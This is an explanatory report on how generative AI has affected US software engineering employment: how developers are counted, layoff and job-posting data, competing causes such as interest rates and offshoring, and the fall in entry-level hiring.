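# Job Displacement Among Software Engineers and Their Routes into Other White-Collar Work

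## Who software engineers are and what it means to lose an occupation

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI systems have learned to do a large part of the code-writing, which has made software engineers the standard test case for how AI affects educated office workers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, starts from the premise that if generative AI is going to change the job market much, the change should appear first among software engineers. Most of the research covers the United States, so American figures and job categories dominate the discussion.

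People who disagree about AI and programming jobs are often counting different things. They may be counting jobs or people, and by "displacement" they may mean that engineers were fired or that students never became engineers.

### How many there are and what they earn

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives the usual official figure of 1,717,800 developer jobs for 2025, and another 187,600 jobs for testers, who look for faults in software. Both numbers come mainly from employers' reports.

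Interviewers for the government's household survey, the Current Population Survey, ask people every month whether they work and at what. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, which come from that survey, put 2,330,000 developers in the labour force. Of these, 76,000 had no job, which leaves about 2.25 million at work. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, the Boston University economist Bessen (2026) puts the number at 2.5 million by February 2026. Data USA's *Software developers* gives a count of 2,019,249 for 2024.

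Timing and noise explain some of the spread. The employer survey pools three years of responses, so its count lags when the occupation is growing. The household survey has a smaller sample, and statisticians update its population estimates every January. A February figure 250,000 above the previous year's average therefore does not mean that firms hired 250,000 developers.

Workers and employers also seem to describe the same job differently. Employers report 187,600 testers, while the household survey finds 77,000, presumably because many testers tell the interviewer that they are software engineers. That can't explain the whole difference between the two sources, because the household survey counts about 2.7 million developers, testers and computer programmers (a separate official category) at work, while the employer-based figures count about 2.0 million jobs in those occupations. Employers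 presumably classify some of the other 700,000 people as managers, analysts or another type of engineer.

Employment figures are best taken from a single survey, because the 800,000 difference between one source's 1.7 million jobs and another's 2.5 million does not reflect job growth.

The median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, against $50,980 for all American workers. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460, a threshold well above the national median, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. A typical engineer who loses the occupation could therefore take a large pay cut and still earn more than the median American worker. Most developers work outside the famous technology companies. Software publishers employ one developer in ten, finance and insurance firms slightly more, and firms that design computer systems for other organisations 29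 percent.

### Programmers, developers and the trouble with labels

American statistics divide the people who write software into two main groups. A software developer works out what users need and designs a program to meet it. A computer programmer turns the design into code, then tests and repairs it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, these duties overlap in some businesses, and some programmers become developers with experience. Programmers earn less than developers, with a median of $100,390 in May 2025.

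The programmer category has been shrinking for 25 years. *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, 492,000 in 2003, 425,000 in 2019 and 352,000 in 2025. Viewed alone, these figures suggest a disappearing occupation, and when AI arrived, some press coverage linked the decline to it. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that programmer employment had fallen 27.5 percent since about 2023, to its lowest level since 1980. The article explained that developers are a different category, but its headline, which reaches more people, did not.

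The timing of the fall is the first of several reasons to doubt that the series mainly records people losing work. More than half of the fall since 2000 happened by 2003, two decades before ChatGPT. The number also dropped from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, but it then rose by 27,000 in 2025.

The size of the decline in programmers also depends on whether employers or workers report it. Employers reported 367,880 programmers around 2009, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*, which reprints national figures. By May 2025 they reported 92,230, a fall of 75 percent, according to WageDex, a site that republishes the federal employer survey. Over the same years, the household series, in which workers describe their own jobs, fell by 18 percent. Changes in the official occupation codes complicate the comparison, but the wide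 gap suggests that employers changed workers' job titles much faster than the work itself changed.

In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, DeLong gives figures of 500,000 American programmers in 1995, and 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million developers in 2025. In DeLong's account, the job itself changed. The programmer of 1995 translated a fairly well-specified business need into code. The developer of 2025 assembles existing components and is responsible for the result, from design to emergency calls at night. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) similarly argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that programmers handle only the execution of a project, a layer whose decline began long before AI sped it up.

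If a company with a hundred programmers changes the title of forty of them to developer, its programmer employment falls by 40 percent even though nobody has lost a job. Counting programmers and developers together corrects this error, but it can still miss real job losses. If a bank dismisses forty programmers and hires forty other people as developers, the combined headcount stays the same while forty people are out of work. Detecting those losses requires data that follow individual workers.

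### Six states that are easy to confuse

"Losing an occupation" can mean any of the following.

1. Laid off: the employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. Economists call the person a displaced worker. A layoff is an event, and a better job may follow on Monday.
2. Never hired: the person trained for the occupation, looked for a first job in it and did not get one.
3. Unemployed: the person has no job, is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks.
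4. Out of the labour force: the person neither works nor looks for work, whether because of retirement, study, illness or discouragement.
5. Working in a lesser job: the person works, but at something that needs less skill and usually pays less. When this follows a job loss, economists call it occupational downgrading.
6. Unemployable: the person wants work and lastingly cannot get any job at all. Writers often use the word loosely for someone who cannot get a comparable job, which is a far larger group.

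Official statistics classify every adult as employed, unemployed or out of the labour force. "Laid off" and "never hired" describe how someone came to be without a job. "Unemployable" is a claim about someone's future, which survey interviewers do not record.

A hypothetical graduate shows how job figures can miss people who never get into software work. She finishes a computer science degree, applies for software jobs for two years and gets none. No employer dismissed her, so layoff figures don't include her. While she is out of work and looking, she is unemployed, but the bureau classifies unemployed people by their last job. She has never had one, so she isn't counted in the 3.3 percent unemployment rate for developers. When she takes a job in a coffee shop, she is counted as employed in food service. She is not unemployable in the strict sense, since someone hired her. Her only effect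 on the software figures is that they include slightly fewer young developers than they otherwise would. To detect that shortfall, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the change they are studying.

The second person is a 52-year-old developer whose employer lays him off. He looks for work for four months, then gives up and lives on his savings. He was unemployed while he was looking, but now he is out of the labour force and no longer counts in the unemployment rate. If 10,000 of the 76,000 unemployed developers of 2025 had done the same, the rate would have dropped from 3.3 to 2.8 percent without anyone finding a job. He may be unemployable if he would still take a job but nobody will hire him. If he no longer wants one, he has retired, though he may not be sure himself which is true.

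The third is an engineer who, after a layoff, becomes a project manager at 70 percent of her former pay. If she used to earn the developer median, she now makes about $95,000, nearly twice what the median American worker does. Such a pay cut is plausible, since project management specialists had a median wage of about $102,000 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), three-quarters of the developer median. Her new job pays less, but it is hard to say whether it is less skilled, because the bureau's profile lists project management among the positions that developers advance to. She is clearly not unemployable in the strict sense, but she is in the loose sense, so any estimate of how many engineers could become unemployable depends heavily on which sense it uses.

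### What each kind of data covers and misses

The household survey is the only one of the main sources that covers people without jobs, which makes it indispensable for the 52-year-old. It also includes the self-employed. But its sample is small. The 2025 unemployment rate for programmers, 2.2 percent, rests on an estimated 8,000 people, which in a national sample means a handful of respondents. Interviewers visit a household for four months, stop for eight and return for four, so the survey cannot follow anyone through a five-year loss of earnings. Because of the 2025 government shutdown, nobody collected the October data, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) warns that the 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with other years. Crane and Soto found that total employment in the household survey grew 0.3 percent in the year to March 2024, against 1.2 percent in the payroll count.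 They rescaled the numbers, because otherwise many occupations would have shown a slowdown that did not happen.

The employer survey is much larger, with a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces, and firms rather than workers assign the occupation. Crane and Soto think its estimates are probably the more accurate. It leaves out the self-employed and people without jobs. It is fine for measuring the size of an occupation but slow to show sudden changes. The May 2025 estimates, for example, combine six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

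The monthly job count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026) comes from employers' payrolls. It is prompt and reliable, but it sorts jobs by industry rather than occupation, so if a hospital dismisses its developers, the loss appears under hospitals. Private payroll companies hold more detailed records, which some researchers have obtained, showing individual workers' ages and job titles month by month. These records cover only the companies' clients, so researchers lose track of workers who move to a firm outside that group.

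Online professional profiles can be used to follow one person from job to job over many years, which the surveys do badly. An engineer who became a project manager would probably list the new job and its dates. But people write their own profiles, and someone who left software for a job in a shop has little reason to add it. Profiles therefore tend to make what happens after a layoff look better than it was.

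Job postings give an early sign of what employers want. The *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) from the trade association CompTIA counted 57,386 postings for software developers and engineers in May 2026, about 2,000 more than in April. Postings don't directly measure hiring, however, because one advertisement may represent ten openings or none, and firms fill many jobs without advertising.

Layoff announcements are the most vivid evidence of job losses among software engineers, but also the least useful. They rarely break the cuts down by occupation, and they miss the jobs that firms quietly decline to fill, which is the problem graduates face. The reasons that companies give are not much use either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial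 trouble. Yet companies have rarely cited AI in legal filings in New York State, which added a box for it to its compulsory layoff notices in March 2025. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked the box, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. Employers may have reasons to leave it empty, so Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat the accuracy of the filings as uncertain.

### What "AI exposure" means

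None of these sources records whether AI caused anything, so researchers studying AI's effects usually combine them with a score for AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. One influential score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. Other scores match real conversations with AI systems to lists of tasks.

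In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own composite measure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It ranks every occupation on three scores of what AI could do and two of what people use it for, takes the median within each group, and sorts occupations into four bands from low to very high. The bureau states that exposure is not a forecast of job loss and does not separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one.

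Crane and Soto compared Eloundou's exposure measure with one based on use of Anthropic's Claude and found that only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth under one measure were in the top fifth under the other. However, more than 98 percent of people who write code were in the top group under either measure.

Even these scores need to be interpreted with care. They mostly draw on O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what each occupation does, which lists many design tasks and client meetings for software developers. Crane and Soto's method at first rated developers as fairly light users of programming skill, but they overrode that rating based on what developers report doing all day. The three scores in the bureau's composite that measure what AI could do reflect the technology as of mid-2023 at the latest, which is a long time ago for coding tools.

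## Layoffs and slower job growth in software since 2022

The United States has more software developers than it had when ChatGPT launched, but several hundred thousand fewer people in coding jobs than if hiring had continued at its earlier pace. Much of the public argument comes from people who cite only one of these facts.

Bessen counts over 400,000 more developers in February 2026 than in 2022, an increase from about 2.1 million to 2.5 million. February 2026 was a record month, and the gain is roughly 150,000 if measured to the household survey's 2025 average instead. Bessen attributes the growth to customers buying more software as it gets cheaper and better.

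### How far coding jobs fell behind

Crane and Soto wanted to estimate how many coding jobs there would have been if nothing had affected coders in particular. To define coders, they used the O*NET database, which rates the importance of programming in about 900 occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and set the cutoff at 2.76. Computer programmers (4.75) and database administrators (3.47) are well above it, while computer scientists and web developers (2.78) are just above it. The cutoff deliberately excludes IT managers (2.75). Coders made up 3.7 percent of American employment in 2022, or about 5.7 million people.

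Software developers make up only 37 percent of the people counted as "coders" in this study, a group that also includes network administrators, people who program factory machines and a few astronomers.

Crane and Soto then fitted a line to the logarithm of the monthly number of coders, so that the slope is a growth rate, and let the line's level and slope change in November 2022. They did this for the whole economy, for the industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, and for all other industries.

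| Industries | Coder growth per year before ChatGPT | Coder growth per year since | Change after allowing for industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.2 points |
| Coding-heavy | 6.1% | −0.1% | −3.6 points |
| The rest | 3.9% | 1.9% | −3.0 points |

At the earlier growth rate of 4.9 percent a year, the number of coders would have risen from 5.7 million to 6.6 million in three years. At 1 percent a year, it rises to only 5.9 million, a gain of about 175,000 that leaves employment some 700,000 below the old trend. This small gain also helps to reconcile the two counts. If developers alone gained between 150,000 and 400,000 jobs, the other coding occupations together must have stood still or shrunk, partly because employers were retitling programmers as developers.

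Some of the 700,000 reflects conditions across whole industries rather than anything specific to coders. If banks have a bad year, for example, they hire fewer coders and fewer of everybody else. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other employment in the same industries. For each month, they multiplied the share of coders working in each industry by the growth in that industry's employment of everyone except coders, then added up the results.

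Suppose 60 of 100 coders work in software firms and 40 in banks. In one year the software firms' other staff grows by 2 percent and the banks' other staff shrinks by 1 percent. The counterfactual growth for coders is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8 percent. If the number of coders falls by 2 percent, industry trends explain none of the fall, and the 2.8-point gap is due to something specific to coders. The method assumes that firms keep the same mix of occupations when they grow or shrink for ordinary reasons.

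With this control, coder employment growth has been 3.2 percentage points a year lower since November 2022 than before. Coder employment was already growing about one point a year more slowly than the counterfactual, and the 3.2 points are in addition to that gap. The estimate stays between 3.0 and 5.9 points when Crane and Soto exclude the pandemic, exclude 2022 and 2023, or look at either group of industries alone. They also ran the same test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI, where AI should have had no effect, and found a change of 0.3 points that they could not distinguish from zero.

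They tested whether the control can distinguish the two kinds of shock by applying it to occupations whose history economists already understand, using census data from 1980 to 2012. It attributed the fall in sewing machine operators mostly to their industry, which is right, since imports were shrinking American textile making as a whole. It attributed the fall in telephone operators to a shock specific to the occupation. The number of bank tellers stayed roughly flat after cash machines arrived, but banks grew a great deal, so the control shows a large negative shock to tellers. This is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves out the possibility that cash machines helped banks grow by making branches cheaper to run. The same limitation applies to AI and software.

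The exact size of the gap is uncertain. When Crane and Soto make the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stay negative, but about half lose statistical significance. A formal search for the date of the change gives June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, though the gap does not widen much until mid-2024. They suspect that the search conflates the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI.

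The industry control may also attribute too little of the slowdown to the industries themselves. In the coding-heavy industries, coder growth slowed by 6.2 percentage points, of which the control attributes 2.7 to the industries. But Crane and Soto show payroll figures, from a far larger sample, in which total employment in roughly the same industries went from growing 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic to shrinking 1 percent a year after ChatGPT, a slowdown of 4.8 points. The payroll totals include the coders, so they overstate the industries' part, but a rough correction leaves about two points specific to coders, compared with 3.6 in the table. The finding for the remaining industries, which employ about half of all coders, does not have this problem.

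Crane and Soto make a rough estimate of what the three points mean as a headcount. Reducing the 5.7 million coders of November 2022 by 3 percent a year for three years gives a loss of about 500,000. They say explicitly that they do not read this as the number of jobs AI has eliminated. Many of the missing coders found work in other occupations, some of it good, and the calculation ignores AI's effect on employment elsewhere. They do not expect to find 500,000 extra unemployed coders, and the 2025 figure of 76,000 developers out of work is consistent with this. Average pay for coders shows no break in 2022, though this could be because the remaining workforce is older and more experienced.

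Their figures also cannot show whether AI was already doing the work. An employer who expects AI to take over some coding next year has a reason to stop hiring now, because hiring and firing both cost money.

### Layoffs and the reasons that companies give

The standard count of announced layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. American employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). That was 41 percent fewer than a year earlier, but large federal layoffs had raised the 2025 total. Technology firms announced 178,450 cuts, 16 percent more than a year earlier and about a quarter of the 2026 total.

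AI has become one of the main reasons employers give for job cuts. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that employers attributed 121,401 cuts to AI in 2026 through October, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 28 percent of November's 75,321 cuts, which brings the 2026 total attributed to AI to about 142,000.

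Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and about 21,000 in November. A few large announcements can move the count that much, as can a change in the reasons companies choose to give, so the drop between May and October does not mean that AI became worse at office work.

Employers have a strong incentive to cite AI as a reason for layoffs. According to a review published by Brookings, people who are regularly asked how they plan to save money with AI have a reason to overstate its role in their decisions, and a chief executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to overhiring after the pandemic. This fits the survey evidence that hiring managers emphasize AI because it sounds better than financial trouble.

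Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) breaks down job cuts by reason, and the categories add up exactly to the total of 529,914, so each cut is counted under a single reason. AI accounted for 116,175 cuts, market and economic conditions for 105,335 and restructuring for 73,649. If a firm reorganises because sales are weak and because AI now handles some of the work, its cuts have to be counted under one of those three. The AI figure can therefore be too high or too low, and some of the cuts listed under restructuring were probably due in part to AI.

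Challenger's figures are for planned cuts, and they include the full number announced even when a company intends to spread the cuts over several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced a plan in November to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The figures also include workers who are not engineers. The technology sector's cuts include recruiters and salespeople, and many of the employers that blamed AI for cuts in November were insurers and makers of consumer products.

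Economists at Goldman Sachs keep a similar tally. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month across the whole economy. Goldman's model, which tries to capture all of AI's effects on employment, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. The tally is lower partly because it leaves out jobs that firms leave unfilled or never create. Those jobs probably matter more than layoffs in software, where total employment has grown slowly rather than collapsed.

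### Job postings since the 2022 peak

Advertised software jobs fell much further than employment did. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* is an index of advertisements on a large job site, with February 2020 set at 100. According to International Business Times, it peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to a low of 61.1 in May 2025 and recovered to 78.1 by October 2026. Postings are now 28 percent above their low, but about a fifth below their pre-pandemic level and only a third of their peak. The peak is a poor baseline because it came during a hiring frenzy, but software postings are also weak compared with before the pandemic. In June 2026, postings for all occupations were at 101.0, almost exactly their February 2020 level, while software postings were at about 73.

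Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found a recovery in software postings, which rose almost 15 percent from late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, while postings overall fell 7 percent. If better coding tools were steadily reducing demand for engineers, software postings should have fallen over this period. However, senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, with some overlap between the two. The market has therefore improved less for a laid-off engineer with eight years' experience in an unfashionable language than the 15 percent rise implies.

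In *State of the tech job market*, a November newsletter analysis of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, however, Rachitsky (2026) concluded that demand for engineers has stalled. Those listings are global, while Indeed's index covers employers of every kind in the United States. Most American developers work outside technology companies, so banks, insurers and consultancies could be hiring while software companies are not.

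### Interest rates, overhiring, offshoring and AI budgets

ChatGPT was one of several things that affected the software business in 2022. Another was higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March. Higher rates hurt software more than most businesses because firms pay developers before the product earns money, and many young firms relied on investors for funding.

The timing of the fall in postings supports this explanation. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compares quarterly postings since 2018 for occupations with high and low AI exposure. The two groups diverged before 2022, with no clear further break afterwards, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If AI were responsible, they should have diverged only after ChatGPT appeared. Brookings cites two other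 studies, by Iscenko and Millet and by Frank and colleagues, in which the decline also began before ChatGPT.

This is strong evidence that AI did not cause the collapse in postings. It can still be consistent with Crane and Soto's finding that the gap in employment grew mainly from the middle of 2024, because postings reflect new hiring, while employment is the total number of people in work. If firms cut their hiring in 2022 and keep it low, the number of coders keeps falling further behind its old trend for years, even if nothing new happens in 2024. The late widening is therefore compatible with both an effect of AI and the continuing effects of the 2022 slump.

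Crane and Soto's industry control removes only shocks that affect everyone in an industry alike, so it can miss those that hit coders harder than their colleagues. For example, expensive credit may lead a firm to cancel new products but keep its accountants. A change in tax law could have a similar effect. From 2022, American firms had to deduct research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Researchers disagree about whether firms cut research spending in response. Crane and Soto also found the slowdown in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the tax rule should matter less, and they treat this as some evidence against the tax explanation.

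Overhiring explains the slowdown in coding-heavy industries better than it explains the slowdown in coding jobs. Payrolls at software publishers grew by more than 10 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022 and then stopped growing. By mid-2025, total employment in coding-heavy industries was about on its pre-pandemic trend, which suggests that a hiring boom had unwound. But employment of coders also fell relative to that of other workers in the same industries. Overhiring would explain that only if firms had hired too many coders in particular, and the number of coders in late 2022 was only about level with its pre-pandemic trend.

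Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a company closes a team in Ohio and opens one in Bangalore, the share of coders among its American staff falls, and Crane and Soto's method shows the same shock to coders as if AI had replaced the team. In one of their test cases, data entry clerks, the control shows a large shock from the 1990s, which they think offshoring may have caused. They leave open how AI and offshore coding affect each other.

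Recent hiring figures from India offer little support for the offshoring explanation. Job postings there were 8.3 percent higher in July 2026 than a year before, but IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports weaker hiring in technology, with a 24 percent drop in postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support. If a lot of American software work had moved to India in 2026, technology postings there should have risen. However, infrastructure, operations and support jobs are not mainly developer jobs, and the figures don't show where firms moved work in 2022 or 2023.

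Companies can also cut engineering jobs to fund AI spending, even if AI does none of the engineers' work. Goldman Sachs estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, and American investment in AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that money for jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves. Once the building boom ends, a company could refill a job that it cut to pay for data centres, but it would have no reason to refill one that AI had automated. Spending on AI best explains job cuts at the few giant companies that do most of that spending, and they employ a minority of American developers.

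Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably account for most of the fall in postings in 2022 and 2023. AI may plausibly have caused some of the shortfall in coding jobs since 2024, either because firms are using it or because of what they expect from it, but nobody has separated its share from the lingering effects of the slump or from offshoring. The three points a year are better read as an upper limit on AI's direct effect on coders so far than as an estimate of it.

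### Outside the United States

The best-known European evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of individual workers to government records of their jobs and pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, uses such data for eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development. According to Crane and Soto's summary, the use of generative AI had little effect on wages or employment. Individual records are better evidence than American monthly totals because they follow the same people before and after they adopted the tools. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools mostly answered questions and completed lines of code. Most of the American shortfall had not yet appeared by then, so the Danish result does not contradict Crane and Soto's.

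More recently, postings for software developers have risen in Britain as well as in the United States. British postings were 14 percent higher in August 2026 than in January 2025, while vacancies of all kinds fell by about 10 percent (Fortune, 2026). In both countries, senior roles and jobs directly linked to AI made up much of the increase. British developers also lost many jobs after 2022, so the American tax change is unlikely to have been the main cause of the slump.

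## Fewer jobs for beginners

Employers are advertising for senior engineers again, but people at the start of their careers have suffered most of the measurable losses. This is mainly because employers didn't hire them, rather than because they lost jobs they already had.

A firm that wants fewer engineers usually cuts hiring first because cancelling a job advertisement costs nothing and rarely makes the news. Dismissing an engineer may mean paying severance, and the firm loses what that person knew about its systems.

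Employment among young workers also depends more on hiring, because workers keep aging out of the group. A company with 100 developers aged 22 to 25, 25 of each age, has to hire 25 new 22-year-olds a year to replace those who turn 26. If it hires only 20 a year and nobody quits, it will have 80 developers in this age group after four years, a 20 percent fall without any dismissals. The number of developers in their thirties doesn't change, because the company hired them before the cut. So when employment falls for the young and holds steady for everyone else, some of the difference may arise because a hiring cut reaches the youngest group first. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI spares experienced engineers.

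### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow a fixed set of client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and the records give each employee's age and, for most, a job title. The economists ranked occupations by Eloundou's exposure score, divided them into five groups, and compared the two most exposed groups, which include software development, with the other three.

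Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore have 89 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace. By the same calculation, the gap was 15 percent with data up to July 2025.

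The 19 percent is the employment gap between two groups of young people, and it covers customer service and other office work as well as software. It amounts to a modest number of jobs, roughly 40,000 in the sample. This estimate uses a nearly identical ADP sample of 4.6 million people, in which workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Employment among exposed workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent.

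Brynjolfsson and colleagues also counted how many people joined and left these firms. The gap came from hiring, which fell for young workers generally but fell further after 2022 for those in exposed occupations. Departures of young workers have also fallen since 2022, by at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. If employers were replacing young staff with AI, departures should have risen in the exposed occupations. However, the economists cite a California study with signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

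Base pay has hardly changed, but the figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a software engineer's pay.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a separate series for software developers. Its July 2026 update reports large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. The growth among older developers explains how total employment can keep rising slowly, as Crane and Soto found. The modest declines would also be expected if the small groups of beginners hired in 2023 and 2024 are now reaching their late twenties. Customer service representatives have a similar age pattern, while stock clerks, whose work AI barely affects, have almost none.

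### What employers ask for

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found that junior software developer postings fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They used a database of nearly all American online job postings. They counted a posting as junior if it asked for three years' experience or less and senior if it asked for four or more, and left out the roughly one in three that gave no figure.

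That shift came on top of a much larger fall in total postings, of 58 percent between October 2022 and October 2023 in the sample used for the estimate.

Westby and colleagues ran the same comparison on other occupations to test whether juniors were doing badly everywhere. They found no clear change among mechanical engineers, who need similar degrees but do more hands-on work. In other computing occupations, junior postings also fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ones, and the fall in software was a further 11 to 13 percent larger. The decline was therefore partly common to computing and partly specific to software developers.

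The average software posting asked for 5.30 years of experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 years a year later. The average could have risen because employers advertised more senior positions or because they asked for more experience in the same positions. To separate the two effects, the researchers recalculated the average with the old mix of job titles and the new requirements, and then with the new mix and the old requirements. Higher requirements within the same titles added about 0.35 years, while the change in mix had almost no effect. Graduates would therefore have qualified for fewer of the same kinds of jobs.

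Learning AI skills does not seem to have protected beginners from the decline. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior software postings that asked for skills such as machine learning fell from 1,915 to 1,029, a drop of 46 percent. (The paper gives 86 percent, apparently because it divides by the later figure.) Senior postings that asked for these skills fell by only 9 percent. Westby and colleagues also report that junior jobs shifted towards communication and problem solving, but this result is weak because it depends on extending a one-year trend in a straight line. For communication, that line gave juniors a predicted share of zero.

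Employers can raise requirements for reasons other than AI. Modestino's earlier research found that they ask for more when workers are plentiful and relax again when workers are scarce, and laid-off engineers were plentiful in 2023. Junior postings also fell almost immediately after November 2022, too soon for many firms to have reorganised their teams around a chatbot released that month. I think most of that first drop came from the hiring slump, which tends to hit beginners hardest.

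Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for changes in job tasks over a longer period and across the whole economy. They used a language model to estimate the share of work in 9.4 million American job postings that AI could speed up. That share declined from the third quarter of 2023. About half of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about 40 percent came from firms changing the tasks within the same kind of job. Junior postings changed in both ways. Senior postings changed earlier, mainly because firms changed which jobs they advertised.

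### How many young people start new jobs

Job postings don't measure actual hiring, and ADP's data covers only its clients. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, looked for the same pattern in the government's household survey. They scored occupations by how much of the work people already use Claude to do, then measured how many 22-to-25-year-olds started a new job each month in the most exposed quarter of occupations and in occupations with no exposure.

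The share of young people starting unexposed jobs held steady at about 2 percent a month, while the share starting exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point. The two rates diverged in 2024. On average, the rate of starting exposed jobs was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. Workers over 25 had no such decline.

Massenkoff and McCrory call the result "just barely" statistically significant, meaning it only narrowly passes the usual test for ruling out chance. The survey contains few people of this age who change jobs in any month, and respondents sometimes misreport changes. The economists also point out that young people who were not hired into exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, found other work or gone back to study. They found no increase in unemployment among exposed workers, young or old. This is consistent with fewer beginners being hired, because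 an occupation's unemployment rate does not count people who never entered it. The estimate is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the payroll data in direction, age pattern and, roughly, timing.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they have not measured AI's effect. They tested several of their critics' alternative explanations by holding a trait of each occupation constant. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error, shown in brackets, could easily be due to chance.

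| Held constant | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. But the rate measure is coarse and does not account for age. The economists also found that the gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This shows that the pattern extends beyond software, but it does not explain why young developers in particular lost ground. In software, interest rates remain a good explanation for the first year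 or two.

Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler found that it could, but applying their measure of remote work, which the economists borrowed for the table, barely shrinks the payroll gap. I don't know of a convincing reason for the disagreement.

The most serious objection concerns education. When the comparison is between occupations with similar shares of graduates, such as young developers with young nurses rather than with warehouse staff, the gap shrinks by half or more, and chance could explain what is left. One interpretation is that graduates in general are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that AI is good at the things people learn at university, so holding education constant removes part of the effect being measured. The economists say they can't tell which is right, but they found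 a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second interpretation.

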